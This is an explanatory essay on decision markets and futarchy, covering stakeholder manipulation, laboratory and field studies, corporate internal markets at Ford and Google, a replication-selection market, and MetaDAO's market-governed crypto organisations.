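The payment schemes described so far assume that a forecaster cares only about her pay, but the people who know most about a decision often care which way it goes. Suppose a landlord owns the only suitable premises in Arcadia and will gain $6,000 if the company opens its shop there. Everyone else correctly values Arcadia shares at $80 and Boston shares at $120, and the company will choose the town with the higher closing price. The landlord can try to change the decision by trading to push the Arcadia price above the Boston price.

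### Two ways to buy a decision

Say each share that she buys or sells moves the price by $0.40, and nobody else reacts. To put Arcadia ahead, she can buy 100 Arcadia shares, which raises their price from $80 to $120 and costs her $100 a share on average. One more share settles it. Alternatively, she can sell 100 Boston shares, also at $100 on average, which pushes the Boston price down to $80. The exchange cancels every trade in the losing town, so the two methods cost her money in opposite cases:

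| | Company opens in Arcadia | Company opens in Boston |
|---|---|---|
| She bought Arcadia shares | gains $6,000, loses $2,000 on the shares | refund |
| She sold Boston shares | gains $6,000, refund | loses $2,000 |

If she raises the price of the action she wants and the company chooses it, she loses money, because she paid more than $80 for shares that settle at $80. If she lowers the rival's price instead and gets the action she wants, she loses only the use of the money that the exchange held as security. She loses money on those trades only if the company opens in Boston.

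Let p be her chance of success. Buying Arcadia shares earns her $4,000 × p on average, and selling Boston shares earns $8,000 × p − $2,000. Selling is better if she is more likely than not to succeed, for example because she can sell seconds before the close. Either method costs her less than it would in a market where every bet settles, because there she would lose the $2,000 whichever town the company chose.

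### Who gains by correcting the price

Other traders can see that Boston shares are too cheap, but their purchases stand only if the company chooses Boston. Suppose the landlord has pushed the Boston price down to $70. A trader who can only afford to raise it to $75 gets a refund, but one who can raise it past $80 needs to buy about 26 shares at an average price of roughly $75 and expects to make over $1,100. The landlord can respond by selling more, which ties up more of her money and increases her loss if she fails. The company's choice then depends on which side can bring more money before the market closes.

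The incentives are worse if the landlord has inflated the Arcadia price instead. Anyone who sells an Arcadia share at $120 expects to gain $40, but only if the company still chooses Arcadia. If the sellers push the price below Boston's, they all get refunds. They therefore have a reason to sell to her, but not to push the price low enough to change the decision.

Their selling still limits her, because she has to keep buying to hold the price up. After spending $2,000 to reach $120, she loses about $40 on every further share, so another 100 shares use up the rest of her $6,000. The forum question *Manipulation resistance of futarchy* gives the general limit. A trader with a private benefit B who has to hold n shares will pay, on average, up to B/n more per share than the shares are worth. With 200 shares, she would pay up to $30 more, or $110 per share.

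A manipulator in a decision market can't prevent short-selling by refusing to lend her contracts. That tactic can work in stock markets, where short-sellers borrow existing shares. In a decision market, a trader can pay the exchange for a complete set of contracts and sell the one she thinks is overpriced, so she doesn't have to borrow anything and is limited only by her own money.

Hanson recommends letting insiders trade to counter selection bias, but insiders are the people most likely to have a stake in the decision. Stakeholders have already tried to buy the decisions they wanted in crypto organisations that act on market prices.

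### Manipulators as a source of profit

In his slides on conditional markets, Hanson lists "incentives to bias" as a potential problem. He answers that someone who trades to move a price loses money to better-informed traders, and so pays them to find out the truth.

In *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy*, Hanson and Oprea (2009) add a manipulator to economist Albert Kyle's standard model of trading, in which informed traders hide among others whose orders are unrelated to the asset's value. The manipulator wants the price to be near some target and is worse off the further the price is from it. The other traders don't know the target, but they have a rough idea of where it is likely to be.

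In this model the manipulator's average target has no effect on prices. If everyone expects a landlord to push the price up by about $10, they discount her orders by that amount. Only the unpredictable part of her trading moves the price, and that part also increases what informed traders can win. This leads more people to become informed, so greater uncertainty about the manipulator's target can make the price more accurate on average.

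The argument holds for a market in which bets settle, but refunds weaken it. Traders who buy the landlord's Boston shares collect the subsidy only if Boston is chosen, and by then her attempt to prevent that choice has failed. The argument also depends on traders who can research the question and have enough money to act on what they find. A company's internal market with a dozen participants may lack both.

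### Manipulation in ordinary markets

People have often tried to move the prices of ordinary prediction markets. According to *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025), politicians have bet on themselves to look more likely to win. When the American government cancelled its planned Policy Analysis Market in 2003, some people feared that terrorists would trade to mislead observers. The market would not have taken bets on where or when an attack would happen.

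Prices in laboratory markets have stayed fairly accurate when some traders tried to manipulate them. Hanson, Oprea and Porter published an experiment in 2006 that used an older design by Plott and Sunder. An asset paid one of three amounts, chosen at random. Half of the traders learned one amount that it would not pay, and the other half learned the other, so together they knew the answer. In some sessions, certain traders had an extra incentive to move the price. According to *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* (Teschner, Rothschild and Gimpel, 2017), these manipulators failed to make the price less accurate.

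In the experiment in *Can Manipulators Mislead Market Observers?*, observers with no information of their own forecast an asset's value from its price, and some traders had a stake in what the observers forecast. These traders tried to influence the observers, but there was no evidence that the forecasts became less accurate.

Deck, Lin and Porter (2013), in *Affecting policy by manipulating prediction markets*, found the opposite when manipulators were well funded and had no aim except manipulation. Such traders could destroy the market's usefulness, and they fooled observers who relied on the price. The landlord resembles these manipulators if her stake is large compared with the money in the market. In a laboratory experiment published in 2022, managers who suspected manipulation made too little use of the prices and chose worse policies, even when there was no manipulation.

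Rasooly and Rozzi ran a field experiment on 817 Manifold markets. They chose at random whether to raise each market's price by five percentage points, lower it by five, or leave it alone. They recorded prices every hour for 30 days and once more after 60 days. Other traders undid part of the change, mostly in the first week, but the effect was still visible after 60 days.

Prices recovered more fully in markets with more traders and more activity, and where another forecasting site listed a probability for the same question. Traders with no other source treat the price as information, so some come to believe the false price. A follow-up in markets using a currency redeemable for dollars gave broadly similar results.

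These markets were small, with 27 traders each on average. Rasooly and Rozzi excluded any market where moving the price by five points would have cost more than 200 units of play money, or about $2 at the rate for charitable donations. A stakeholder could easily spend more than that, but a larger market would also attract more people to correct her. Rasooly and Rozzi suspect that their price changes lasted partly because five points looked plausible. In a decision market, a five-point change is enough to alter which action is chosen whenever the forecasts for the two best actions are less than five points apart.

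*Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, January 2026) studied much richer manipulators in a computer simulation with no human traders. One hundred software agents, each with a noisy view of the true odds, bet on an election. A "whale" with far more money always valued the contract at $0.60, about $0.10 too much. It needed about 40% of all the money in the market to cause a meaningful error, and well-informed agents made money at its expense.

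In their mathematical analysis, the lasting error in the price equals the whale's share of the money times the error in its valuation. A whale with 40% of the money and a $0.10 error therefore leaves the price off by $0.04. The 40% threshold depends on the whale's error being modest, but a stakeholder who trades as though a $0.50 contract were worth $1 needs only 10% of the money to move the price by $0.05. One trader can plausibly hold such a share. PredictIt capped traders at a few thousand dollars per market, whereas Kalshi announced in 2024 that it could handle single trades of up to $100 million.

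The simulated distortion lasted longer when the other agents were slow to change their minds. When they copied the market price, the price also began to swing back and forth. Every bet in the simulation settles, so the simulation can't measure how much refunds help a manipulator.

### An experiment with refunds

Teschner and colleagues ran what they believe was the first experiment to isolate the effect of refunds. It used two urns, each with 100 balls, of which either 32 or 68 were black. A computer played a decision maker who wanted to draw a black ball but didn't know what was in either urn. The participants, who knew the contents of both urns, traded in one market for each urn through an automated market maker. The computer then drew a ball from one urn, and trades on the other were void.

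The participants had no stake in which urn the computer chose. Their reason to mislead it was the one Othman and Sandholm had identified, the profit from correcting the worse option's price. Teschner and colleagues set the opening prices so that misleading the computer was profitable in half of the rounds, where it earned on average five times as much as honest trading. They also turned away nearly half of the volunteers for failing a test on the rules.

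In the first experiment, 398 people each traded alone for eight rounds under one of four rules:

| How the computer chose an urn | Worse urn had the higher price | Computer chose the worse urn |
|---|---|---|
| It drew from both | 17.4% | no choice |
| Coin toss | 18.9% | 50.0% |
| Lottery favouring the higher price | 21.5% | 40.2% |
| Always the higher price | 21.8% | 21.8% |

Traders occasionally misled the computer. The worse urn had the higher price in 17% to 19% of rounds even when traders couldn't profit from lying, and that share was only about three or four percentage points higher when they could influence the choice. Teschner and colleagues report that in trial runs they felt tempted to trade honestly, although they knew how to manipulate the market.

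The second experiment put 186 people in pairs for two-minute rounds and compared the coin toss with always following the higher price. Prices were no less accurate when the decision followed the price. Teschner and colleagues conclude that a second trader eliminates manipulation, since each trader can profit by correcting the other's misleading trades.

The data are too noisy to support so strong a conclusion. When lying was profitable, the estimated effect of the rule on the combined error in the two prices was −0.6 points, with a standard error of 5.0, so the data are compatible with effects between about −10 and +9. The 5.7-point effect in the first experiment is well within that range, so the pairs may have lied as much as the people who traded alone.

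They also conclude that choosing by lottery makes decisions worse without making traders more honest. Their lottery did perform badly, but they tested only half of the remedy that Chen and colleagues proposed. The other half is to divide payments by the probability of the chosen action, and the paper doesn't describe doing that.

None of these traders had a stake in the decision anywhere near the landlord's $6,000. They earned about $2.50 each for 15 minutes' work. According to Teschner and colleagues, two of those researchers had earlier run an experiment with traders who did have an outside interest in the decision, and it produced evidence of manipulation.

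A simple precaution is to hide the closing time. The American Civics Exchange, which awarded cash prizes according to its prices at the end of each month, found that traders were moving prices just before the deadline, when nobody had time to respond. It switched to a random, unannounced time on the last day. This prevents the landlord from timing her sale of Boston shares for just before the close, although she can still outspend everyone throughout the day.

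### Pork, Inc.

If bets stand only when a lottery makes the decision, refunds no longer favour the manipulator, because the prices don't determine which bets stand. But the essay that introduced the bronze bull argues that this design lets the rich buy decisions more cheaply.

In one example, a government must award a contract to Pork, Inc. or to Honest Little Guy, a smaller firm that would do more for national welfare. In 1% of cases, a coin flip picks the firm and the bets stand. In the other 99%, all bets are refunded and officials choose freely, picking the firm with the higher price about 80% of the time. If Pork keeps its own price higher, officials give it the contract about 79% of the time (0.99 × 0.8). Its bets on itself stand only when the coin picks it, which happens 0.5% of the time.

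Let B be the value of the contract to Pork and L the money it stakes. Its expected gain is

0.792 × B − 0.005 × L

which stays positive until L reaches about 158 times B. To win a contract worth $1 million, Pork could stake up to $158 million and still expect to come out ahead.

The formula makes two doubtful assumptions. One is that Pork would get nothing if it left the prices alone. Officials pick the lower-priced firm 20% of the time, so Pork would win in 19.8% of cases anyway. Manipulation adds 59.4 percentage points, so the limit falls to about 119 times B.

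The essay's other assumption is that Pork loses its whole stake whenever the coin picks it, but on average it loses only what it overpaid. If it buys contracts at $0.60 that are worth $0.50, it loses an average of a sixth of its stake, and the limit rises to more than 700 times B. Correcting both assumptions strengthens the essay's conclusion.

These limits are the most Pork would be willing to stake. How much it needs to stake depends on how many traders bet against it, and traders have little reason to do so. Someone who sells a Pork contract at $0.60 risks $0.40 to gain an average of $0.10 if the bet stands. The bet stands only 0.5% of the time, so her expected return is 0.125%, less than a month's interest in the savings account described earlier.

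A commenter on the essay suggested that traders use collateral that pays out only in the random branch, like the lottery claims described earlier. If a $1 claim costs half a cent, the seller can cover her $0.40 risk for $0.002 and expect to gain $0.0005, a return of 25%. The essay's author first took the proposal to mean trading on credit, and objected that losers could default and that nobody would have real money at stake. But traders pay for these claims in full, and each claim pays its dollar exactly when a trader needs it to cover a bet. The issuer doesn't have to worry about better-informed buyers, because a public lottery decides which claims pay.

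The claims would help both sides. Pork could cover its $158 million of bets with claims costing about $0.8 million. Its opponents could now match it, and the more it overpaid, the more they would expect to earn. That should be enough to counter Pork in a market with many well-informed traders. For a small contract that few outsiders understand, Pork might still be the only one with a reason to trade.

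### Paying an expert to be neutral

When there is only one expert and the expert's interest in the decision is known, the decision maker can cancel out that interest. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) uses the example of a mayor who must hold a ceremony in the park or a banquet hall. Suppose she chooses the hall if the forecast chance of rain is 40% or more, and pays the local weather forecaster $100 times the quadratic score. The forecaster believes the chance of rain is 30%. He expects $79 if he reports 30% and $78 if he reports 40%. If the owner of the hall is a relative who will give him more than $1 for the booking, he will exaggerate the chance of rain.

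Suppose the kickback is $20. Boutilier proposes paying the forecaster the ordinary score minus whatever he gains from the mayor's decision. If he exaggerates, he expects $78 from the score plus $20 from his relative, minus the $20 deduction, for a total of $78. If he reports honestly, he expects $79. Boutilier proves that a payment rule makes honesty optimal if and only if the payment plus the forecaster's own benefit from the decision forms a proper scoring rule.

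The forecaster may refuse to take part if the deduction would leave him worse off than staying out. The mayor can then add $20 when she chooses the park instead of deducting $20 when she chooses the hall. His incentives are the same, but she pays more.

For this to work, the mayor has to know how much money each decision is worth to the forecaster, and how that amount depends on the weather. She also has to be able to observe the outcome whichever decision she makes, as she can with rain. The forecaster doesn't need to know her 40% threshold in advance, as long as he can check afterwards which venue she chose.

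If the mayor is slightly wrong about his interest, the harm is limited. Suppose she underestimates the kickback by $1. Lying then gains him $1, but misreporting by d costs him $100 × d². He will therefore lie only if his true forecast is within ten percentage points of her threshold, where the two venues are almost equally good for her. Paying him four times as much would halve that range. Boutilier proves general limits on how far an expert will misreport and how much the decision maker can lose. He also shows that the penalty for misreporting needs to be steep only near the forecasts at which her decision changes.

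In a market, this method would require knowing every trader's interests, and the decision maker might have to pay each trader more to take part. Asking traders about their interests wouldn't be enough, because a forecaster who claimed that his relative had promised him $50 would collect $50 every time the mayor chose the park.

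## Conditional markets in firms, elections, science and forecasting platforms

Outside crypto, people have run conditional markets on elections, products, scientific studies and world events. In most of them nobody had promised to act on the prices, and no organiser divided payouts by the probability of the chosen action. The exception is a 2021 market whose prices decided which published experiments a team of researchers would repeat.

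### Choosing a nominee from the Iowa markets

The University of Iowa's business school has run the Iowa Electronic Markets since 1988 for teaching and research. According to the University of Iowa's *New study looks at why it's difficult to manipulate prices*, traders can stake up to $500 of their own money, and the markets on presidential vote shares have missed the result by about 1.1 percentage points on average.

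In 1996 the exchange ran markets on who would win the Republican nomination alongside markets on each party's share of the November vote, conditional on the Republican nominee. Berg and Rietz (2003), in *Prediction Markets as Decision Support Systems*, argue that Republicans could have used these prices to choose a nominee. The prices implied that Bob Dole was a weak candidate and that Bill Clinton would beat him. The party nominated Dole anyway, and he lost by about eight and a half points.

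Dole's defeat fits the forecast, but it is weak evidence about whether another nominee would have done better. The prices for his rivals assumed that they had won the primaries, which would itself have been a sign that they were strong candidates. Suppose a little-known governor has a 20% chance of being a gifted campaigner who would win 52% of the November vote, and would otherwise win 42%. Primary voters find out during the campaign and nominate him only if he is gifted. His conditional price should then be 52, although a party that committed to him in January should expect 0.2 × 52 + 0.8 × 42 = 44. If everyone knows that his primary opponent, a veteran senator, would get 46, the governor's price is six points higher than the senator's, even though the senator's expected vote share in January is two points higher. Primary voters are not misled, because they learn whether the governor is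 gifted before they choose, but the prices would mislead a donor who switched from the senator to the governor in January.

The economists Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz discuss conditional contracts on the 2004 presidential election in a chapter of Hahn and Tetlock's *Information Markets* (2006). To estimate an event's effect on an outcome, they suggest using instrumental variables, a statistical method that relies on finding something that changes the chance of the event but can affect the outcome only through that event.

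The chapter compares George W. Bush's chance of re-election with the S&P 500 share index on election night in 2004. Incoming results can change the odds sharply within a few hours while the economy stays the same, so any matching move in share prices is probably a reaction to the odds. If Bush's chance had risen from 50% to 80% while shares rose 0.6%, that would imply that traders valued shares about 0.6% / 0.3 = 2% higher under Bush than under John Kerry.

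Even this estimate is imperfect, because the same results also change the odds for Congress. Wolfers and Zitzewitz accept that the method is limited without a good instrument, and a party choosing a nominee will seldom have one. A court ruling that kept a candidate off a state's ballot over a missed deadline might serve as an instrument, since it would lower his chance of the nomination without being evidence about his appeal.

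### The market that the Pentagon cancelled

The American government came close to running such markets on foreign policy. In 2001 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's research arm, began funding the Policy Analysis Market, which Hanson helped design. The designers planned for about 10,000 traders, who would bet on politics in the Middle East and on the welfare of the United States. An automated market maker would have let traders combine several events in one contract, such as a bet on unrest in Jordan if American troops left the region.

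On 28 July 2003, Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan denounced the project at a press conference as a betting parlour on atrocities. A small corner of the sample screens on its website had shown bets on the assassination of Yasser Arafat and the overthrow of the king of Jordan. The Pentagon cancelled the market within a day, so it produced no results.

Hahn and Tetlock support such markets, though they wrongly describe this one as a plan for bets on terrorist attacks. Even they think it was foolish to introduce the idea with the hardest case. If the government could have learned about terrorists' plans from the prices, terrorists could also have learned about the government's plans, and they could have made money from what they knew.

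### Car features at Ford

Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013), in *Corporate Prediction Markets*, studied markets that Google, Ford and Koch Industries (called "Firm X" in the published version) ran for their own staff. Most were ordinary prediction markets with no condition attached. Ford's staff, for example, forecast weekly sales of six models with a mean squared error 25% lower than the company's expert forecaster's. With only 13 weeks of data, that gap could be luck (p = 0.104).

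Google's staff bet in internal markets on whether the company would meet its quarterly goals, and executives acted on a price at least once. Google had failed for six quarters to hire a senior executive for a new project, and its staff had bet heavily against success. Another executive brought up the prices at a company meeting and announced changes to the plans and to the kind of candidate Google wanted. Google filled the post that quarter. The prices had shown that the old plan was failing, but finding out which change would help would have taken a market for each plan.

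Ford's markets on car features came closer to informing a choice. Employees in marketing, engineering and vehicle design bet on whether a proposed feature, such as an in-car vacuum cleaner, would reach a set level of interest in a focus group when offered at a stated price. Each contract opened at 0.5 and paid 1 if the feature reached that level. Winnings counted towards a lottery for a few $100 gift certificates. Because focus groups are small and expensive, and employees are numerous but biased, Ford asked employees to predict the focus group's reaction instead of giving their own, and combined their forecast with the actual result.

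The forecasts were much too high for features that traded below 0.7. Features with mixed support among employees never seemed to reach the required level of interest, while prices for the most popular features were more accurate. The opening price explains part of the error, because early trades stayed close to 0.5. But Cowgill and Zitzewitz found nearly the same pattern after excluding the first 100 trades on each feature.

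The essay *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* suggests that this was decision selection bias, because traders assumed that any feature managers paid to test must have some merit the traders had missed. This explanation doesn't fit the rules Cowgill and Zitzewitz describe. Ford eventually showed every feature to a focus group and never reversed a trade, so traders could learn nothing about a feature from the fact that Ford tested it.

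Selection bias would also produce a different kind of error, because a price distorted by selection is still right on average for the bets that stand. Ford's traders overpaid on bets that did stand, so they misjudged the focus groups. Some may have wrongly believed that Ford would test only promising features, a misunderstanding of the rules that a clearer explanation would have fixed.

Enthusiasm for the company's own ideas seems a more likely cause, though Ford's data can't confirm it. Betting on a feature's success always meant buying, so the data can't distinguish optimism from a general preference for buying over selling. The 2013 draft reports an optimism bias at both Google and Ford, but the abstract of the published version, *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2015), mentions it only at Google.

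Google's bias matters for decision markets because it was concentrated in bets on whether the company would finish projects on time, which its staff could influence. People working on a project, and their friends, tended to take the optimistic side. Other well-informed employees bet against them, and the bias had largely disappeared by the end of the period studied. Koch's markets showed almost no bias, but they covered things like commodity prices that no employee controlled, and Koch's traders were far more active, averaging 220 trades each compared with ten at Ford. A company that asks its staff to forecast the results of each of its plans is therefore asking the kind of question on which Google's staff were least reliable, at least until they had some practice.

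After two weeks, Ford stopped settling its feature markets by focus group and paid traders according to the closing price. Traders then had to guess what other traders would pay, which economists call a beauty contest, so any price that people expected could sustain itself. In 2011 the company said that trading in its feature markets had led it to drop the vacuum cleaner and a Ford-branded bike carrier. If the markets still overpriced weak features, as they had early on, rejecting a feature because of a low price was fairly safe, but keeping one because it traded at 0.6 would have been riskier.

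### Why managers resist

Companies often abandon these markets even when the forecasts are good. Information Transfer Economics (2015), a personal blog, reports Hanson's remark that the companies in the study had discontinued theirs. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Robin Hanson on January 15, 2014* (2014), he calls most organisations' reluctance to use the markets hard to explain. He suggests that people in power may not want a market to spread information that only they had, or to change opinions about who knows what. *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting* (2021), a review by the forecasting group Samotsvety, adds that the markets would make it harder for persuasive people with no track record or money at stake to create a consensus. Managers who rose through persuasion therefore have a reason to dislike them.

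Hanson also proposed a test to persuade sceptics. Once the Fortune 500 markets had run for a while, someone could compare the share gains of companies that followed the prices with those of companies that did the opposite. But companies would choose which group they were in. Boards that do what outside investors expect may be better run in other ways, so their shares could do better even if the prices contained no information.

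*Power Futarchy*, a later post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, explains the resistance more bluntly. A company could run markets on its total share value given each major choice, such as an acquisition, and choose according to the prices. But chief executives want to keep control even when giving it up would make the company more profitable, so they block such markets. Hanson doubts that investors can force them to accept the markets, since investors can't even stop managers from adopting poison pills, which are takeover defenses that hurt investors.

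Hanson therefore proposes markets that serve the managers. Traders would forecast a measure of a manager's success over the rest of her career, given each choice she could make. The markets would be advisory. Anyone able to do her serious harm would receive a stake in her success and could not reduce it below zero by trading, so that nobody could profit from sabotage. Hanson thinks this might reduce the damage from office politics, because rivals would notice one another's plans earlier. He also thinks companies might gain overall, since helping managers succeed helps profits on average.

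This might overcome managers' objections, but it makes several other problems worse. Some bets on a career would take decades to settle. The manager knows her own intentions better than any trader does, so the price for each choice would partly reflect what making it would reveal about her. She would also learn which choices help her at the company's expense, and a company that sponsored the market would be paying for that advice. Hanson replies that some schemes would fail if there were an open market, and that refusing to open one on an important choice might look suspicious. That may restrain a manager whose colleagues pay attention to the prices. But he also expects market prices to discourage senior managers from giving such markets to subordinates several levels down, which would leave the advice with the people who already have the most power.

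### Choosing which experiments to repeat

*Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* (Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) reports the most careful test of a binding decision market outside a laboratory. Scientists often repeat published experiments with new participants to see whether the results hold, but they don't have the resources to repeat them all. The team collected 41 social science experiments published in the journal *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* between 2015 and 2018. All had recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

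Over two weeks in November 2021, 162 researchers made 4,412 trades on whether each result would replicate. Each researcher started with 100 tokens worth $50 and traded with an automated market maker that used Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule. A replication counted as successful if it found a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original.

The team announced beforehand that it would repeat the 12 studies with the highest closing prices, the 12 with the lowest, and two drawn at random from the other 17. Each of those 17 had a 2/17 chance of selection, so a winning share in one of the two drawn paid 17/2 = 8.5 tokens instead of one. Shares in the 15 studies not selected paid nothing. This is the method of dividing payments by the probability of the chosen action, which two members of the team, Yiling Chen and Thomas Pfeiffer, had helped develop.

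The repeats ran from January 2022 to October 2023, with 3.5 times as many participants as the originals on average:

| Price group | Chance of being repeated | Payout per winning share | Average closing price | Results that held up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 highest | certain | 1 token | 0.87 | 10 of 12 |
| 17 in the middle | 2 in 17 | 8.5 tokens | 0.57 | 0 of 2 |
| 12 lowest | certain | 1 token | 0.30 | 4 of 12 |

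The prices for the top and bottom groups were close to their success rates. But each group had only 12 studies, so the 95% confidence intervals for those rates are wide, from 52% to 98% for the top group and from 10% to 65% for the bottom one. The difference between the groups has a p-value of 0.036. The team describes this as suggestive because it had decided in advance to call a result significant only below 0.005.

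How well the ranking predicts success also depends on how success is defined. If a replication succeeds whenever its effect is not significantly different from the original, six of the top 12 fail and only three of the bottom 12. That criterion is lenient towards small original studies, whose estimates were so imprecise that almost any later result is compatible with them. The traders were also betting on a different criterion.

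The team repeated studies from both ends of the price range because it needed outcomes at very different prices to test whether the prices contained information. Four successes among only the 12 lowest-priced studies, for example, would have been weak evidence that they did. About half of the results in earlier projects of this kind held up, and if every study had an even chance whatever its price, four or fewer of 12 would succeed about one time in five. The team had checked its plan by resampling data from earlier markets 10,000 times. If the new market was as accurate as the old ones, the plan had a 91% chance of detecting a link between price and outcome even at the 0.005 level. The new market was somewhat less accurate, with a correlation of about 0.5 instead of the expected 0.67.

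The rule is better suited to a test than to everyday use, because it leaves the middle of the price range almost unexamined and money goes to repeating studies that nearly everyone expects to succeed. The team suggests that a funder looking for false results should repeat the studies with the lowest prices, plus at least one chosen at random. A funder who wants to learn the most from each replication could pick the studies priced near 50%.

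A survey of the same 162 researchers did almost as well as the market. Before trading, they estimated each study's chance of success, without payment for accuracy. Their average estimates had a correlation of 0.48 with the outcomes, compared with 0.51 for the market prices. The market was somewhat more accurate by average error (0.35 against 0.42), but the difference in squared error (0.188 against 0.202) could easily be due to chance. The team concludes that simple polls may be more practical because they cost less.

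The traders also had an easier task than they would in a company's market. Repeating an experiment doesn't affect whether its finding is true, so they were estimating a fact about each study rather than the effect of an action. A market on whether to open a shop in Boston would need this design's incentives for honest trading, but its traders would also need some insight into cause and effect, an ability the replication market didn't test.

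### Conditional questions on forecasting sites

Metaculus, a site where people submit probabilities and earn points for accuracy, lets users link two questions into a conditional pair. Forecasters give one probability for the second event if the first happens and another if it doesn't. Once the first question is settled, the site annuls the forecast for the branch that didn't happen. On Manifold, users write the condition into the question, and the market's creator cancels all trades if the condition isn't met. Nobody is bound to act on these forecasts. As is typical, nobody trading in the play-money market on a NATO no-fly zone had any say in the decision.

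Readers can check conditional forecasts for consistency before the events are decided. Suppose a site gives the first event a 30% chance, and the second a 50% chance if the first happens and 20% if it doesn't. The second event should have an overall chance of 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 29%. If a separate question puts it at 40%, at least one of the four numbers is wrong. On Manifold, a trader can try to profit from the mismatch, though refunds and thin trading limit the profit.

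Consistent forecasts can still be inaccurate, and their accuracy is hard to measure. People can check only one forecast in each pair, and they can almost never check one that depends on an unlikely event. A site could therefore build a good record on likely conditions while its forecasts for unlikely ones remained guesses. Decision makers often want the forecasts for unlikely conditions most, because they are considering something unusual.

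Even a perfect forecasting record wouldn't show that the gap between the two forecasts measures a causal effect. To test that, a site would usually need conditions decided at random. Bolton Bailey's coin market on Manifold was a rare exception, because everyone knew the odds of each choice from the start.

A site could get more such tests by attaching conditional pairs to randomized trials. Forecasters would estimate a patient's recovery with and without a drug, and the trial's results would settle both forecasts. Dynomight's proposal for funding trials by market would produce this kind of data as a by-product. These data could be used to measure how well forecasters judge the effects of drugs, but a good record on drugs might not carry over to wars or elections, where nobody can run such a trial.

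## Decision markets that bind crypto organisations

The replication team committed to following market prices for a single project, but some crypto organisations let prices control their spending all the time. These are decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which keep their money and rules in software on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. Members hold tokens, which they can trade much like shares. They usually vote on proposals with one vote per token, and the software can then carry out the result, for example by making a payment.

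### Why some DAOs replaced votes with markets

Few token holders vote. Strnad (2025), in *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance*, points out that studying a proposal is rarely worth a small holder's time, because her vote will almost never change the result. This leaves most decisions to a few large holders, who have 76.2% of the voting power according to Cong, Rabetti and colleagues (2024). Weiss (2026), in *Crypto's most controversial governance idea is making a comeback*, quotes a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz who thinks the industry has spent ten years learning that direct democracy is a bad idea.

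Blockworks' *Understanding futarchy on Solana* gives the example of a DAO that pays rewards in newly issued tokens, which dilutes everyone's holdings. The members who collect the rewards vote to keep them, and most of the others don't vote. If the DAO uses a market instead, anyone who thinks that cutting the rewards by 70% would raise the token's price can make money by trading on that belief. Rich traders still have more influence than poor ones, but supporting a proposal that the token's price won't justify costs them money.

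### A MetaDAO proposal from start to finish

MetaDAO, which launched in November 2023 on the Solana blockchain, runs such markets for itself and for other DAOs. One of its own proposals was to build Futard.io, a site for launching joke currencies whose holders would govern them by market. Delphi Digital's *Markets Will Save the World* explains the trading with an example in which META, MetaDAO's token, costs $1,000 on the open market, $1,100 in the "pass" market and $900 in the "fail" market.

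Traders deposit META or USDC, a token worth one dollar, and the software splits each deposit into a "pass" version and a "fail" version. According to an audit by the security firm Neodyme, traders swap pass-META for pass-USDC in one market and fail-META for fail-USDC in the other. Suppose a trader thinks META will be worth $1,200 if MetaDAO builds the site. She deposits 1,100 USDC, receives 1,100 pass-USDC and 1,100 fail-USDC, and spends all her pass-USDC on one pass-META.

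| What she now holds | If the proposal passes | If the proposal fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 pass-META | becomes 1 META | worthless |
| 1,100 fail-USDC | worthless | becomes 1,100 USDC |

If the proposal passes, she has bought one META for $1,100, and if it fails, she has her money back. This is the called-off bet from the shop example, but nobody has to reverse any trades. Tokens for the outcome that didn't happen become worthless, and everyone still holds their tokens for the outcome that did.

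The software compares the average price in each market over the whole trading period. It also limits how fast the price it records can move, usually to between 1% and 5% of the token's price per minute, according to Reflexivity Research's *MetaDAO Overview*. If the limit is $20 a minute and trading lasts three days, someone who pushes the pass price from $1,000 to $1,500 five minutes before the close raises the recorded price by only $100 and the three-day average by about seven cents. A manipulator therefore has to hold the price up for days. Late news also has little effect on the average, so if traders discover an hour before the close that a proposal is a fraud, it may still pass because of the earlier prices.

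The pass average must also beat the fail average by a set margin. With a margin of 3% and a fail average of $900, the proposal needs a pass average of at least $927. The margin helps stop proposals from passing because of chance price differences, but it also blocks small improvements. If all of a DAO's tokens are worth $10 million, a proposal has to add about $300,000 to pass, so a $20,000 repair that would save $50,000 fails even if every trader approves of it. DAOs can avoid this by giving their staff a budget. On Umia, a newer platform, only spending above a monthly allowance needs a market's approval, according to Blockworks' *Umia Finance Token Transparency Filing*, which Umia filed before it launched.

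MetaDAO's markets don't have full control, because a small group of key-holders can cancel or remove proposals and upgrade the software, according to Blockworks' *MetaDAO Token Transparency Filing*, which MetaDAO supplied. The filing gives the number of signatures required as three out of six in one place and three out of five in another. The company that directs this group, Organization Technology, also builds MetaDAO's software for up to $240,000 a month, under a contract that the markets approved. So the people who can cancel a proposal to cut the company's pay work for that company. MetaDAO says it plans to give up these powers eventually.

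### The token price as the measure of success

In Hanson's futarchy, citizens vote on a measure of welfare before betting begins. MetaDAO's software implements only the betting, as Alea Research notes, because the measure is always the price of the DAO's own token.

This avoids most of the problems of measuring welfare. A winning pass-META turns into an ordinary META, which its owner can sell immediately, so no agency has to calculate anything and nobody waits twenty years to be paid. But the owner's profit now depends on what the next buyer will pay. A trader who correctly predicts that a project will succeed in two years makes nothing this week unless other people come to agree.

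She could hold the token for two years instead, but its price also moves with the whole crypto market. The essay *where are all the decision markets* points out that a trader can therefore be right about a decision and still lose money, which discourages the careful trading that the method needs. The problem is smaller for someone who sells as soon as the market closes, since she bears only a few days of unrelated price changes.

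The token also has to gain value when the organisation succeeds. The crypto company Galaxy argues in *Prediction Markets’ Next Frontier* that many tokens do not, because their holders have no claim on what the organisation earns. Suppose a blockchain's DAO considers a grant to a lending app. If the app's success brings the holders nothing, the pass and fail prices will be the same however good the app is. Galaxy therefore expects decision markets to spread more through new organisations that give holders such a claim from the start than through existing DAOs that would have to restructure their ownership.

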